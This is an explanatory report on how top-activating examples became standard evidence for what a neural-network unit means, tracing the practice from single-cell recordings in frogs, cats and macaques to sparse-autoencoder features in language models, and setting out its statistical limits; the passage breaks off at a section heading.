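# How top-activating examples became the standard evidence for what a neural-network unit means

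## What a top-activating exemplar is and what people infer from it

A top-activating exemplar is one of the inputs, such as photographs or passages of text, that most strongly activate a given unit of a neural network. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, collect a handful of these inputs, look for what they share, and take the shared property as the unit's meaning. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho et al., 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, calls this search perhaps the simplest way to use a dataset to characterize a neuron.

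Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting the insides of language models, has a page for one unit of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The ten texts that activate the unit most are all titles. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the unit's response changes from token to token. The table gives the token where the response peaked and the token after it.

| Text | Peak | Next |
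|---|---|---|
| The Importance of Being Earnest | Importance | of |
| Everything Everywhere All at Once | Everywhere | All |
| To Kill a Mockingbird | Kill | a |
| One Hundred Years of Solitude | Years | of |
| Everything Everywhere All at Once | Everywhere | All |
| A Zebra in Lion Country | Zebra | in |
| A Brief History of Time | Brief | History |
| The Good, the Bad and the Ugly | Bad | and |
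| How I Met Your Mother | Met | Your |
| The Silence of the Lambs | Silence | of |

The reader in this case was a language model. Its output lists several candidates, including "famous book and movie titles" and "first word of titles", and ends with "famous titles and their continuation". One of Neuronpedia's tools for this job, *np_max-act-logits*, supplies 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token, and the ten output tokens that the unit most promotes.

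The label is plausible, but it fits the evidence less closely than it seems to. The model's reasoning repeatedly describes the peak as the first word of a title, but the peak does not fall on the first word in any of the ten examples. One title appears twice, and *A Zebra in Lion Country*, a book about investing, is not very famous. The output tokens included "of", which suits titles, but also "Sincerely" and "thereof", which the model could not fit to the pattern and left out of the label. Ten examples of titles also cannot show how the unit responds to proverbs or advertising slogans, which many people know by heart too.

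### Units, responses and best stimuli

A unit is any single element whose response a researcher studies, such as a nerve cell or an artificial neuron. An artificial neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and passes on one number. In image networks the unit is often a convolutional channel, which applies the same small filter at every position in a picture and so produces a map of numbers. The Gemma unit is a learned feature. Such features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features out of many.

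The activation of an artificial unit is the number it outputs for a given input. The counterpart for a nerve cell is its firing rate, the number of electrical pulses per second. The receptive field of a unit or cell is the part of the input where a change can alter its response. For a cell in the visual system, this is a patch of the visual field. For a channel, it is a patch of pixels, and for a unit in a model like Gemma, it is the current token and the text before it.

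Physiologists who record from single cells often vary one property of the stimulus and plot the cell's response against it, which gives a tuning curve. Suppose a cell fires 50 times a second for a bar of light tilted at 40 degrees, 25 times for a bar at 20 or 60 degrees, and hardly at all at 90. The bar at 40 degrees is the cell's preferred stimulus, the one that makes it fire most among those tried. Another stimulus set (all the inputs that an experimenter tries on a unit, whether paper shapes, images or text) might contain a better one. An experimenter who concludes that the tilt causes the strong response would call the tilt the cell's trigger feature.

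*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses the term "preferred stimuli" for both cells and artificial units. A top-activating exemplar is the closest thing an artificial unit has to a preferred stimulus, and both show only the peak of the response curve. Someone who knows only that a cell responds most strongly to a stimulus at 40 degrees cannot tell whether it is silent at 20 degrees or fires at half its maximum.

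### The ranking procedure

In general form the procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a dataset and run every input x through the network.
2. Record the unit's activation a(x) for each input. If the unit has an activation at every position, reduce these to one number. For text this is usually the maximum over tokens.
3. Sort the inputs by a(x) and keep the k highest.
4. Look for a property that the k inputs share.
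5. Name the unit after that property.

A neuron viewer is a tool that shows the inputs that activate each unit of a model, which automates the first three steps. Language models have recently taken over the other two.

Each step involves a choice that isn't visible in the finished list. The first is the dataset. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the meanings of units that have several, points out that the user's choice of dataset limits which concepts can turn up. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this choice can affect the results. Without changing the network, the researchers ranked sentences from three datasets for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked what various songs mean. Those from Wikipedia reported dated historical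 events, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Researchers also choose whether and how to reduce a channel's many activations on an image to one number. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) mentions the mean and the maximum as ways to summarize a channel's map. Ranking by the maximum favours images with one spot of intense activation, while the mean favours images that activate the channel moderately all over. *DUNE* avoids the reduction by ranking every pair of image and position, so the same image may appear several times on the list.

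The number k is small because somebody has to look at the examples. Nguyen and colleagues describe nine as common practice for images. For text, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and adds five from each quartile of the nonzero activations, so the reader also sees a few weaker responses.

Because people are good at finding patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether they would find them in any ten sentences. They mixed top-ten sets with random sets and did not tell the two annotators which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from neurons and in only 4 of 29 random sets, so the ranking does group related inputs. But they also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets ranked along random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons. A coherent list is therefore weak evidence that this particular unit is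 special within the network.

Using language models to interpret examples also introduces some noise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had language models write labels for features and score them. On three of the four measures, the ten best-scoring features from different random draws of examples overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less.

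### Three claims that one list may seem to support

From the Gemma unit's list, someone might conclude that some famous titles activate the unit strongly, or that a famous title is present whenever the unit is strongly active. A bolder reader might conclude that the unit's role in the model is to represent famous titles. People easily move from one of these conclusions to the next, but each needs different evidence.

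The list alone is enough to show that some inputs with the property activate the unit strongly. But this is a weak claim, because it holds for every property the exemplars share. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch. If all nine top images show birds on branches, then some pictures of birds and some pictures of branches activate the unit strongly, but the list doesn't show which of the two matters.

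The claim that strong activation means the property is present concerns a conditional probability,

P(property | high activation),

the share of strongly activating inputs that have the property. Researchers call it precision or specificity. A top-k list is a direct look at this quantity, with "high" set at the activation of the last input on the list. It is easy to confuse with

P(high activation | property),

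the share of inputs with the property that activate the unit strongly, which goes by the names sensitivity, recall and hit rate. Bayes' rule ties the two together:

P(property | high) × P(high) = P(high | property) × P(property).

Precision and recall are equal only when high activations are as common as the property, or when both measures are zero. If the property is a hundred times as common as high activation, a unit can have perfect precision and still fail to activate highly on 99 in 100 of the inputs its label describes.

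Measuring sensitivity requires a different sample, in which inputs are chosen because they have the property, regardless of how the unit responds to them. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) did this for an image unit labeled "airplane", using 1,000 ImageNet pictures of airplanes and 1,000 of other things. The unit responded much more strongly to the airplanes. But half of the test pictures showed airplanes, and in a collection where airplanes are rare, a larger share of the unit's strong responses would be false alarms.

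In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared precision among a unit's top 60 images with its hit rate over a whole class. They found that precision makes units look more selective than they are. Even the most selective units in AlexNet, an image classifier, had a poor hit rate, a high rate of false alarms, or both.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied features in language models. They had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's activating examples and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored well on the usual automatic test, 82 (about 6%) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not seem to be the reason, because human judges rated 79% of the failed texts they saw as indistinguishable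 from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. The share of such features may be higher in general, because the researchers had first filtered out rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061 of 10,000.

The claim about role differs from the others because it concerns what the rest of the network does with the unit's output, and no ranking of inputs contains that information. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and examined what activates a feature separately from what the feature does. One feature's top texts all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. To find out what the feature does, they fixed its activation at ten times its observed maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This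 is evidence that the feature influences the model's output, but an activation so far above anything in the data may exaggerate the feature's usual effect.

### A toy example

A list of top-activating examples can be far from a summary of the unit. Imagine a unit that responds to 20,000 inputs in a dataset. Of these, 1,000 have property A and a mean activation of 8, and the other 19,000 have property B and a mean activation of 2. Activations vary around these means, but no input with B comes near the strongest inputs with A.

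The top 20 then all show A, just as they would if B did not exist. P(A | top 20) is 1, and anyone who reads the list will name the unit after A. But A contributes 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 to the unit's total activation and B contributes 19,000 × 2 = 38,000, so A's share is only about 17%. Of the inputs to which the unit responds, 19 out of 20 have B.

The precision depends on the threshold for "high". Suppose 900 of the inputs with A and 380 of the inputs with B (2%) have activations above 6. With the threshold at 6, P(A | high) falls from 1 to 900/1,280, or about 70%, while P(high | A) is 90%. P(high | A) can't be determined from the top 20 alone, since they include at most 2% of the inputs with A.

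A's 17% share may not be the right measure of its importance, because adding up activations assumes that an activation of 8 matters four times as much as an activation of 2. If the effect grew with the square of the activation, and every input had its group's mean activation, A's share would be 64,000 out of 140,000, or 46%. Templeton and colleagues reason similarly when they say that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, and that low specificity among very weak ones is not a major concern.

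Oikarinen and Weng measured the impact of each channel in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set the channels to zero one at a time and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each test image. The 15 images that activated a channel most, 0.03% of the set, accounted on average for 0.258% of the channel's total impact. These images therefore had between eight and nine times the impact of an average image, which fits the view that strong activations matter more. But they accounted for little of the total because there were so few of them, and even the top tenth of the images accounted for only 31%.

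They also found a unit much like the imaginary one. It responds strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals. A unit that responds to several unrelated kinds of input is polysemantic, and if one kind always produces the highest activations, a ranked list will make the unit look as if it had a single meaning. But weaker responses can also be related to the strongest ones. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other bridges and landmarks, which looks more like the slope of a tuning curve than a second meaning.

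This report explains how people came to judge what a whole unit means from only the inputs that activate it most strongly, first for nerve cells and later for units in image networks and language models. It also explains why the practice lasted even though people in each of these fields saw early on what a ranking leaves out.

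## Searching for a nerve cell's best stimulus, 1926 to 1959

To compare how strongly two stimuli affect a nerve cell, an experimenter needs a number for each response. Physiologists got that number in the 1920s, when Edgar Adrian in Cambridge and his Swedish visitor Yngve Zotterman recorded from single sensory nerve fibres. The electrical changes in a fibre are only a few millionths of a volt and last a few thousandths of a second, so they needed a vacuum-tube amplifier. In the obituary *Lord Adrian* (1978), Zotterman quotes a letter he wrote in November 1925. They had chosen a small frog muscle with only about 30 nerve fibres, and on 3 November he cut one of these muscles down until a single sensory fibre was left. Its impulses were all the same size, and only their frequency changed with the tension on the muscle.

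Adrian and Zotterman published the work in 1926. Adrian's 1932 Nobel lecture, reproduced in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Edgar Adrian*, reports that the impulses began at about 10 a second and rose to 50 or more as the muscle stretched further. The rate also depended on the speed of the stretch, and some sense organs adapted so fast that the discharge ended before it showed any rhythm. Because the impulses never vary in size, a fibre's message can vary only in their frequency and number. From then on, experimenters could compare the effects of stimuli by counting impulses.

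It was already clear that a stretch receptor responds to stretch, so Adrian did not have to search for a stimulus. When he and a colleague recorded from the optic nerve, they learned little about the light receptors, because several layers of nerve cells had already combined the receptors' signals. It was not obvious what an experimenter should vary to excite a cell that received such combined signals.

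### Mapping with spots of light

Haldan Keffer Hartline, an American physiologist, started with the simpler eye of the horseshoe crab. In 1931 he and Clarence Graham recorded from single fibres of its optic nerve and found that a fibre's firing rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the light's intensity. Hartline then turned to frogs. His 1938 paper, which Ratliff reprinted in *Studies on Excitation and Inhibition in the Retina* (1974), describes the first recordings from single fibres of a vertebrate's optic nerve. These fibres come from the ganglion cells, the last layer of cells in the retina.

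Hartline removed the front half of a bullfrog's eye, teased thin bundles of fibres off the surface of the retina and split them until only one fibre was active. Very few attempts succeeded, and a dissected bundle rarely lasted more than an hour or two. About 20% of the fibres fired for as long as the light was on. Another 50% fired a burst when the light came on and again when it went off, and the remaining 30% fired only when it went off.

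He also moved a small spot of light, sometimes only 0.05 mm across, over the retina to find where it could make a given fibre fire. He called this region the fibre's receptive field. It was usually about 1 mm across, and responses were strongest at its centre. Hartline warned that its extent depended on the size and brightness of the spot and on how well the eye had adapted to the dark, so a measurement meant little unless these conditions were specified. But he found that a fibre gave the same type of response wherever in its field the light fell, and concluded that the type was a fixed property of the cell.

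In cats, a cell's response type was less fixed. Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, shone spots of light through the pupil of a cat's intact eye while an electrode touched a ganglion cell. In one case, a spot 0.2 mm wide near the electrode made the cell fire while the light was on. When he moved the spot half a millimetre away, the cell fired only after the light went off, and at a place in between it fired both during the light and after it. In many receptive fields, the centre gave one of these two responses and the surround gave the other, and the two regions opposed each other.

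The test conditions also affected the result. Kuffler could turn a pure "on" response into an "on-off" response by enlarging the spot, brightening it or dimming the background. Against a bright background, some cells seemed to have only one kind of response, but whenever he searched carefully, he found both. Testing such a cell under only one set of conditions would have made it seem simpler than it was.

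In the same year Horace Barlow, a British physiologist, reported that the frog's "on-off" cells also have an inhibitory surround, where light reduces the response. According to the Wikipedia article *Feature detection (nervous system)*, their receptive fields were about as large as a fly appears at the distance from which a frog can strike. Barlow concluded that the cells were "matched to the stimulus" and acted as "fly detectors". Hartline had described cells by when they fired, but Barlow named these after an object in the frog's world, based partly on what frogs eat. He later theorized that strong firing expresses certainty that a feature is present.

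All these maps depended on the experimenter's choice of stimuli. Ratliff remarked in his introduction to Hartline's frog papers that a receptive field often reveals the technique and temperament of the person who measured it. Hartline accepted in his foreword to the collection that there were many types of response he had not seen in his early work.

### Slits and edges in the cat's cortex

Spots of light stimulated cells well in the retina, but much less well in the striate cortex, the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who worked in Kuffler's department at Johns Hopkins, first tried the same kind of spots in the cortex. In his 1981 Nobel lecture, Hubel recalled that they spent hours on one cell with hardly any result. Then, as they pushed a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument, the cell suddenly began to fire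 rapidly. It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, rather than to the dot. They had not meant to try this line as a stimulus, and the cell responded to it only within a narrow range of tilts.

In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from several hundred cells in 24 lightly anaesthetized cats. They based their findings on 45 of those cells, each observed for two to nine hours. A drug kept the cats' eyes still. For most of the mapping they used small spots of light lasting about a second, and for tests with both eyes they projected the spots onto a screen in front of the cat. They marked on sheets of paper where light excited or inhibited the cell. They counted an area as inhibitory if light there suppressed firing, if the cell fired when the light went off, or both.

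In one cell, for example, a spot of light 1° wide in the centre of the field produced weak excitation. (At arm's length, a fingertip covers somewhat more than 1°.) The same spot 3° to the right produced a weak response when they turned it off, so this area was inhibitory. A spot 8° wide, which covered the whole field, had no effect. Then they tried a slit of light, 1° by 8°. The cell fired strongly when the slit was vertical and not at all when it was horizontal. As they turned the slit towards the vertical, responses appeared and quickly rose to a maximum.

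The map accounts for all of this. The field had a tall, narrow excitatory strip with an inhibitory area on either side. The effects of light on different parts of the strip added up, and light on the flanks reduced the response. A vertical slit fell entirely on the strip. A horizontal slit crossed the strip but lay mostly on the flanks. The large spot covered both the strip and the flanks, so excitation and inhibition cancelled.

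To check this explanation with invented numbers, suppose the strip is 1° wide and 8° tall, with a flank 3.5° wide on each side. Each square degree of light on the strip adds 1 to a total, and each square degree on the flanks subtracts 0.2. The cell fires only if the total is above zero.

| Stimulus | Area on strip | Area on flanks | Total | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° spot in the centre | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Weak |
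| 8° spot | 8.0 | 42.3 | −0.5 | None |
| Vertical slit | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 | Strong |
| Horizontal slit | 1.0 | 7.0 | −0.4 | None |

Tilting the slit 30° from the vertical leaves only 2 square degrees on the strip and reduces the total from 8 to 0.8, which fits the steep rise that Hubel and Wiesel saw. An experimenter who tried only round spots would get a highest total of about 2.2, from a spot about 4° wide. That spot would be the cell's preferred stimulus among those tried, and the results would give no sign that a slit could produce a total more than three times as large.

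For cells like this one, Hubel and Wiesel could predict the preferred stimulus from the map of responses to small spots and then confirm it with a slit. They found fields tilted at various angles, some with an excitatory centre and some with an inhibitory one. One field had only two parts, a small inhibitory region and a much larger excitatory region beside it. The cell responded very strongly to a half-disc of light whose straight border ran between the two regions, but it stopped responding when the border shifted slightly into the inhibitory region.

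Other cells responded too weakly for such a map. For these, Hubel and Wiesel varied the size, shape and orientation of the stimulus until the cell clearly fired. Some cells did not respond to stationary light. One of them responded to a slit moving up and to the right but not to a slit moving in the opposite direction. Hubel and Wiesel inferred from the effective tilts that the cell's field was oblique, but they had no independent map to check this against. They used the strong response to find the stimulus, and that same response was most of their evidence for what the cell responds to.

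An experimenter could also stop searching too early. Nine of the 45 cells responded to light in either eye. One of these had a field with two excitatory flanks in each eye, and it responded well to light on both flanks in one eye. But it responded most strongly to light on all four flanks at once, which an experimenter testing one eye at a time would not have found.

Hubel and Wiesel were cautious about generalizing from 45 cells. Their electrodes might have missed small cells and cells that don't fire without a stimulus. They described common features of the receptive fields but did not sort them into classes. They could not explain some cells' responses by excitatory and inhibitory regions alone, and they suggested that cells responding to slits and edges might feed others that need still more complex stimuli. If so, experimenters would have to search among increasingly complex stimuli.

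### Four kinds of fibre in the frog

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues began *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) by questioning the use of small spots of light to study the eye. Laws established with such spots might be true but misleading if the retina picks out certain patterns instead of sending the brain a kind of copy of the light that falls on it, as was usually assumed. They compared the eye to a man who watches clouds and reports them in code to a weather station. Anyone who can see the same sky can work out the code, but someone who tests the man with flashes of light will fail.

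They therefore wanted as wide a range of stimuli as possible, including things a frog would eat and things it would flee. The frog lay on a cork platform under a moist cloth, facing the inside of an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. Objects with small magnets attached rested on the inner surface, and the experimenter moved them by hand with a larger magnet on the outside. An electrode recorded from fibres in the optic nerve or from their endings in the brain. Nearly all the fibres fell into four classes.

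| Class | What makes the fibre fire | What makes little difference | Width of field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast detectors | A sharp edge that enters the field, even after it stops | The shape of the edge and the size of the object | About 2° |
| Convexity detectors | A small dark object that moves against its background | How much darker the object is, if its edge is sharp | About 7° |
| Moving-edge detectors | Any visible edge, but only while it moves | The length of the edge and which side is darker | About 12° |
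| Dimming detectors | A fall in the amount of light | The general level of lighting | About 15° |

The method in their summary is to find the kind of stimulus that causes the largest activity in a fibre, and then to find the aspect of that stimulus that excites the fibre, such that "variations in everything else cause little change in the response".

Lettvin and colleagues' work on the convexity detectors shows what the second step adds. The first step leads to a small, dark, moving object, ideally about half as wide as the receptive field, but doesn't show which of these properties matter, as with the pictures of birds on branches. They then varied the properties separately. Dimming the light about 300-fold changed the response little. A pale grey disc with a sharp edge worked much better than a disc with a very dark centre that faded into the background, so contrast at the edge mattered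 more than darkness. The fibre did not respond when they moved an 8° dark square through a 7° field with a straight side in front, but it responded well when a corner came first.

They tested movement with a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. Waving the picture in front of the eye had no effect. The fibre responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the picture, but not when they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together. The object therefore had to move relative to its surroundings. A list of the fibre's strongest stimuli could not have shown this without also including the stimuli that failed.

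Ranking inputs by how strongly they activate an artificial unit corresponds to the first step. Looking for what the top inputs share may resemble the second step, but it doesn't involve changing the inputs or checking which changes leave the response the same. Later work has often gone no further than looking for shared features. In the second step, experimenters can vary only the properties they think of, but they can at least prove a guess wrong.

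Even with both steps, Lettvin and colleagues named each fibre in the table after the quality that excites it most. They took each fibre to measure how much of that quality a stimulus has. They were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers", and that name became the subject of a long dispute over "bug detectors". They identified their moving-edge detectors with the "on-off" cells, which Barlow had called fly detectors six years earlier. Tests with a wider set of stimuli had shown that those cells respond to any moving edge, and the insect name had moved to the convexity detectors.

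Anatomy also supported the four classes. The fibres of each class ended at a different depth in the frog's brain, and each layer contained a complete map of the retina. About three months after the experimenters cut the optic nerve, the fibres had grown back into the same four layers. This is good evidence that the classes are real, although it does not show that their names are right. The boundaries were less sharp than the table suggests. Some convexity detectors responded to very slightly curved edges, and recordings from many endings at once averaged out the differences between individual fibres.

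### Why experimenters searched for the strongest response

Lettvin and colleagues considered measuring how each kind of fibre responds across all the properties of a pattern, but decided this was hardly possible. They reckoned that studying curvature alone would require testing at least all arrangements of three moving spots. Even if the spots stay still, three of them can be arranged in 161,700 ways on a 10 by 10 grid. Showing each arrangement once, at one a second without pauses, would take about 45 hours.

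Nobody could record from one cell for 45 hours. Hartline's dissected fibres usually failed within an hour or two. Kuffler could keep an experiment going for 15 to 18 hours, but he could lose a cell if the cat coughed or jerked. Hubel and Wiesel studied 45 cells, none for more than nine hours. An experimenter with so little time will drop a stimulus that does nothing and try variations on one that works. This is efficient, but it leaves most of the weak responses unmeasured, and the search can end at a stimulus that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

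Strong responses are also easier to detect. Many of the ganglion cells that Kuffler studied fired 20 to 30 times a second in the dark. Suppose a cell fires at random, averaging 25 impulses a second, so the count in one second has a standard deviation of 5. If a stimulus adds three impulses a second, the experimenter needs more than 20 one-second trials with the stimulus, and as many without it, before the difference reaches twice its standard error. A stimulus that raises the count to 60 is obvious on the first trial.

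In the cat's cortex the difficulty was often the opposite. The cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded fired between 0.1 and 10 times a second when nothing changed in front of the eye. A nearly silent cell cannot fire much less, so light on an inhibitory region might produce no visible change in firing while the light was on. They got around this by first raising the firing rate with light on an excitatory region and then adding the inhibitory light. Someone looking only for the strongest response has no reason to do this, and will learn little about what suppresses the cell.

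Recording from a cell did not reveal the connections that produced its response. Hubel and Wiesel marked the end of each electrode track with a small lesion and found it again in stained slices of the brain, but this showed where the cells were, not where their input came from. They warned that they used "inhibition" only as a description, because a cell's firing can drop when another cell inhibits it or when a steady source of excitation weakens. Lettvin and colleagues hoped to find the parts of each operation in the bipolar cells, one stage earlier in the retina. Until someone could record there, researchers could not rule out that two cells with the same best stimulus had quite different connections.

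## Ranking stimuli and reading strong firing as certainty, 1969 to 1996

Experimenters had practical reasons to look for a cell's strongest response, and a theory of what strong firing means came later. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), Barlow proposed that a sensory cell's graded response signals how certain it is that the cell's trigger feature is present.

He started from the problem of noise. He thought it was easy to respond to a pattern but hard to avoid responding to other stimuli that contain part of it. Light is also noisy because it arrives in separate quanta (photons). Even under a steady lamp, the number of quanta a patch of retina absorbs varies from moment to moment, so a small rise in the count may be due to chance.

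Barlow gave the example of walking through his dark house towards a swing door. Whether he should put out a hand depends on what he can see, how often the door is closed and how bad it would be to walk into it. His eyes can provide only the first of these. He needs them to provide the probability of the light they received if the door is closed, and the probability of that same light if it is open.

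### Certainty as improbability

To calculate certainty for an idealized cell, Barlow proceeded as a statistician would.

1. Assume that the trigger feature is absent. For a cell whose feature is an increase in light, this means assuming that the light has not increased.
2. Calculate the probability p of the sensory events under this assumption.
3. Take −log p as the measure of certainty, so that less probable events give higher values.

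Suppose a cell has adapted to a light that delivers 100 quanta on average in each interval, and 130 then arrive. If the average is still 100, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √100 = 10. The probability of 130 or more is

P(N ≥ 130 | mean 100) ≈ 0.0023,

and −log₁₀ 0.0023 is about 2.6. Each further unit on this scale means that the events would be ten times rarer without the feature.

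Barlow drew curves for cells adapted to 10, 100 and 1,000 quanta. The same 30% rise gives very different values in the three cases.

| Quanta expected | Quanta absorbed | Probability if the light has not increased | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 130 | 0.0023 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 19 |

He called the logarithm an arbitrary choice, but it has advantages for combining evidence. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add.

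This measure differs from the probability that the light has increased. If the light increases in only one of 10,000 intervals, chance alone would produce a count of 130 or more in about 23 of the other 9,999, so nearly all counts this high would be false alarms. As with the airplane unit, the share of false alarms depends on how common the feature is. Barlow's theory allows for this, because he left prior probabilities and the consequences of mistakes out of the cell's task.

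Barlow and W. R. Levick compared the idealized curves with recordings from cats. They let a retinal ganglion cell adapt to a steady light, then changed the light at the centre of its field for 1.28 seconds. As in the calculation, the response rose more steeply when the background was brighter. But the real responses levelled off at about 100 impulses a second, averaged over that time. Once responses level off, stimuli that differ greatly in certainty would tie at the top of a ranking. Barlow concluded only that graded responses "may" signal certainty.

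### The five dogmas of 1972

In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow made this idea the last of five principles, which he called "speculative dogmas". Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces them. In paraphrase:

1. To understand the nervous system, one should study how individual cells interact, rather than anything larger or smaller.
2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active cells as possible.
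3. Experience and development match the trigger features of cells to redundant patterns in what the senses receive.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a few cells out of a great many at a high level, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word stands for.
5. A high firing rate in such a cell corresponds to "high certainty that the trigger feature is present".

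The fourth dogma makes it reasonable to expect that a word or two can describe a high-level cell. If the fifth is also true, strong firing indicates when the word applies. Together they nearly justify naming a cell after its strongest stimuli, though Barlow did not present them as a method for finding the name. David Marr, a vision theorist, objected to the first dogma. As Information Philosopher quotes him, he thought a description of what cells do leaves out the theory of what they compute.

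Barlow's calculation interprets a cell's firing rate when its trigger feature is already known. An experimenter who ranks stimuli by firing rate has to guess the feature, and several features may fit the same ranking. The idealized cell, for example, responds to an increase in light above the level it has adapted to. When it is adapted to 100 quanta, its response rises across lights of 100, 110, 120 and 130 quanta, so an experimenter who tried only these might call the feature "bright light". The experimenter can distinguish brightness from an increase in light only by changing the background. Once the cell has adapted to 1,000 quanta, a light of 130 is a large decrease and doesn't excite it.

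Properties other than the feature can raise the firing rate. Barlow reproduced Levick's recordings from a rabbit's ganglion cell that responded to a spot moving in one direction but not in the opposite one. The cell responded to the same direction at every level of background light, but it fired more vigorously when the background was brighter. If stimuli were ranked by firing rate, bright scenes would come first, and a reader could easily mistake brightness for part of what the cell detects.

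Barlow himself once overlooked a feature because he was testing for a different one. Some years before 1959, he checked whether cells in a frog's eye respond only to movement in the direction that the frog's eyes follow. Some cells seemed to prefer a direction, but usually not the one he had predicted, so he rejected his hypothesis and paid little attention to the preference. He was not fully convinced that such cells exist until he and R. M. Hill found them in rabbits.

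### The hand at the screen

In *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* (1972), Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender had much less idea of what feature to expect. The inferotemporal cortex lies low on the side of the brain, several stages of visual processing beyond the area where Hubel and Wiesel had found cells that respond to slits. Monkeys that lose it on both sides still see as sharply as before but have great trouble learning to tell things apart by sight.

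The experimenters studied 263 neurons in 17 anaesthetized and paralysed macaques, each facing a screen 57 cm from its eyes. They projected slits of light onto the back of the screen and moved dark cardboard shapes across it by hand. In the main part of the area, the median receptive field covered 409 square degrees, about the size of a square 20° wide. Every field included or touched the centre of gaze.

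One day they had a cell that did not respond to any of their light stimuli. When someone waved a hand at the screen, the cell fired vigorously. They spent the next 12 hours testing paper cutouts to find its trigger feature. When they ranked all the stimuli by how strongly the cell responded, the order matched the stimuli's similarity "(for us)" to the shadow of a monkey's hand, but did not match any simple physical dimension.

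The experimenters could not have drawn a tuning curve for this cell, although Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, call measuring such curves the conceptually simplest approach in sensory physiology. Nobody knew which property of a hand to vary, or on what scale. A ranking needs no such scale because it orders the stimuli by response alone, however many ways they differ. But someone then has to look at the ordered stimuli and judge what changes along the row. Gross and colleagues acknowledged with the words "(for us)" that this judgement was their own.

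Their paper has a figure that shows some of the shapes in a row, in order of increasing effect on the cell. Each shape has a score from 1 (no response) to 6 (the maximum), and some shapes share a score. The figure is an early example of a display that lets readers compare a unit's ranked stimuli with the proposed label. Unlike a list of top-activating exemplars, it also includes shapes that had little or no effect, so readers can see what those shapes lack, at least for the few shown.

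Gross and colleagues also reported a comparison that changed only the direction the fingers pointed. Fingers pointing upwards or sideways worked well, but fingers pointing down had very little effect. They remarked that a monkey usually sees its own hand in the effective orientations, which made them wonder whether the response depended on what the stimulus meant to the animal as well as on its shape.

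### What a place in the ranking depended on

The experimenters called their usual set of stimuli "impoverished" compared with all the shapes they could have used and with the things that matter to a monkey. Of 128 neurons that responded to dark stimuli, about 50 fired most strongly to a rectangle. For the rest, the best stimulus they could find was a particular complex shape. At least three cells preferred coloured pictures, such as photographs of faces or trees, to the standard stimuli, but the experimenters never worked out which features of the pictures mattered. Several cells fired much more strongly to a solid object than to any projected image, even one of the same object.

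Many other cells seemed to have no strong preference for length, width or orientation. Gross and colleagues suspected that some of them had complex trigger features that the experiments had missed. They also noted that few cells responded identically across a range of stimuli, and most seemed to have their own preferences. Two cells could therefore both respond well to one stimulus but differ in their responses to others.

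Of the responsive cells in the main area, 20% responded to stimuli only by firing below their resting rate. Ranking the stimuli for such a cell from highest firing rate to lowest puts the ones that affect it most at the bottom.

The stimulus set also varied from cell to cell. Cells near the border with the preceding visual area often responded readily to slits, so the experimenters were less likely to try odd shapes on them. This unequal testing may explain why more cells in the main area responded to unusual stimuli. Two cells' rankings can be compared fairly only if both cells were tested with the same stimuli.

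The same stimulus could rank differently depending on when it was shown. Most cells responded less and less when stimuli came less than five seconds apart, and some needed more than 15 seconds to recover. Twelve hours allow at most 8,640 presentations at five-second intervals and 2,880 at 15-second intervals. When the anaesthetized animal's brain waves were slow and large, almost all the cells responded weakly or not at all, so a shape shown then would have seemed ineffective. The experimenters learned to restore the faster waves with sounds, touches and smells before they went on.

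### A hand or a set of stripes

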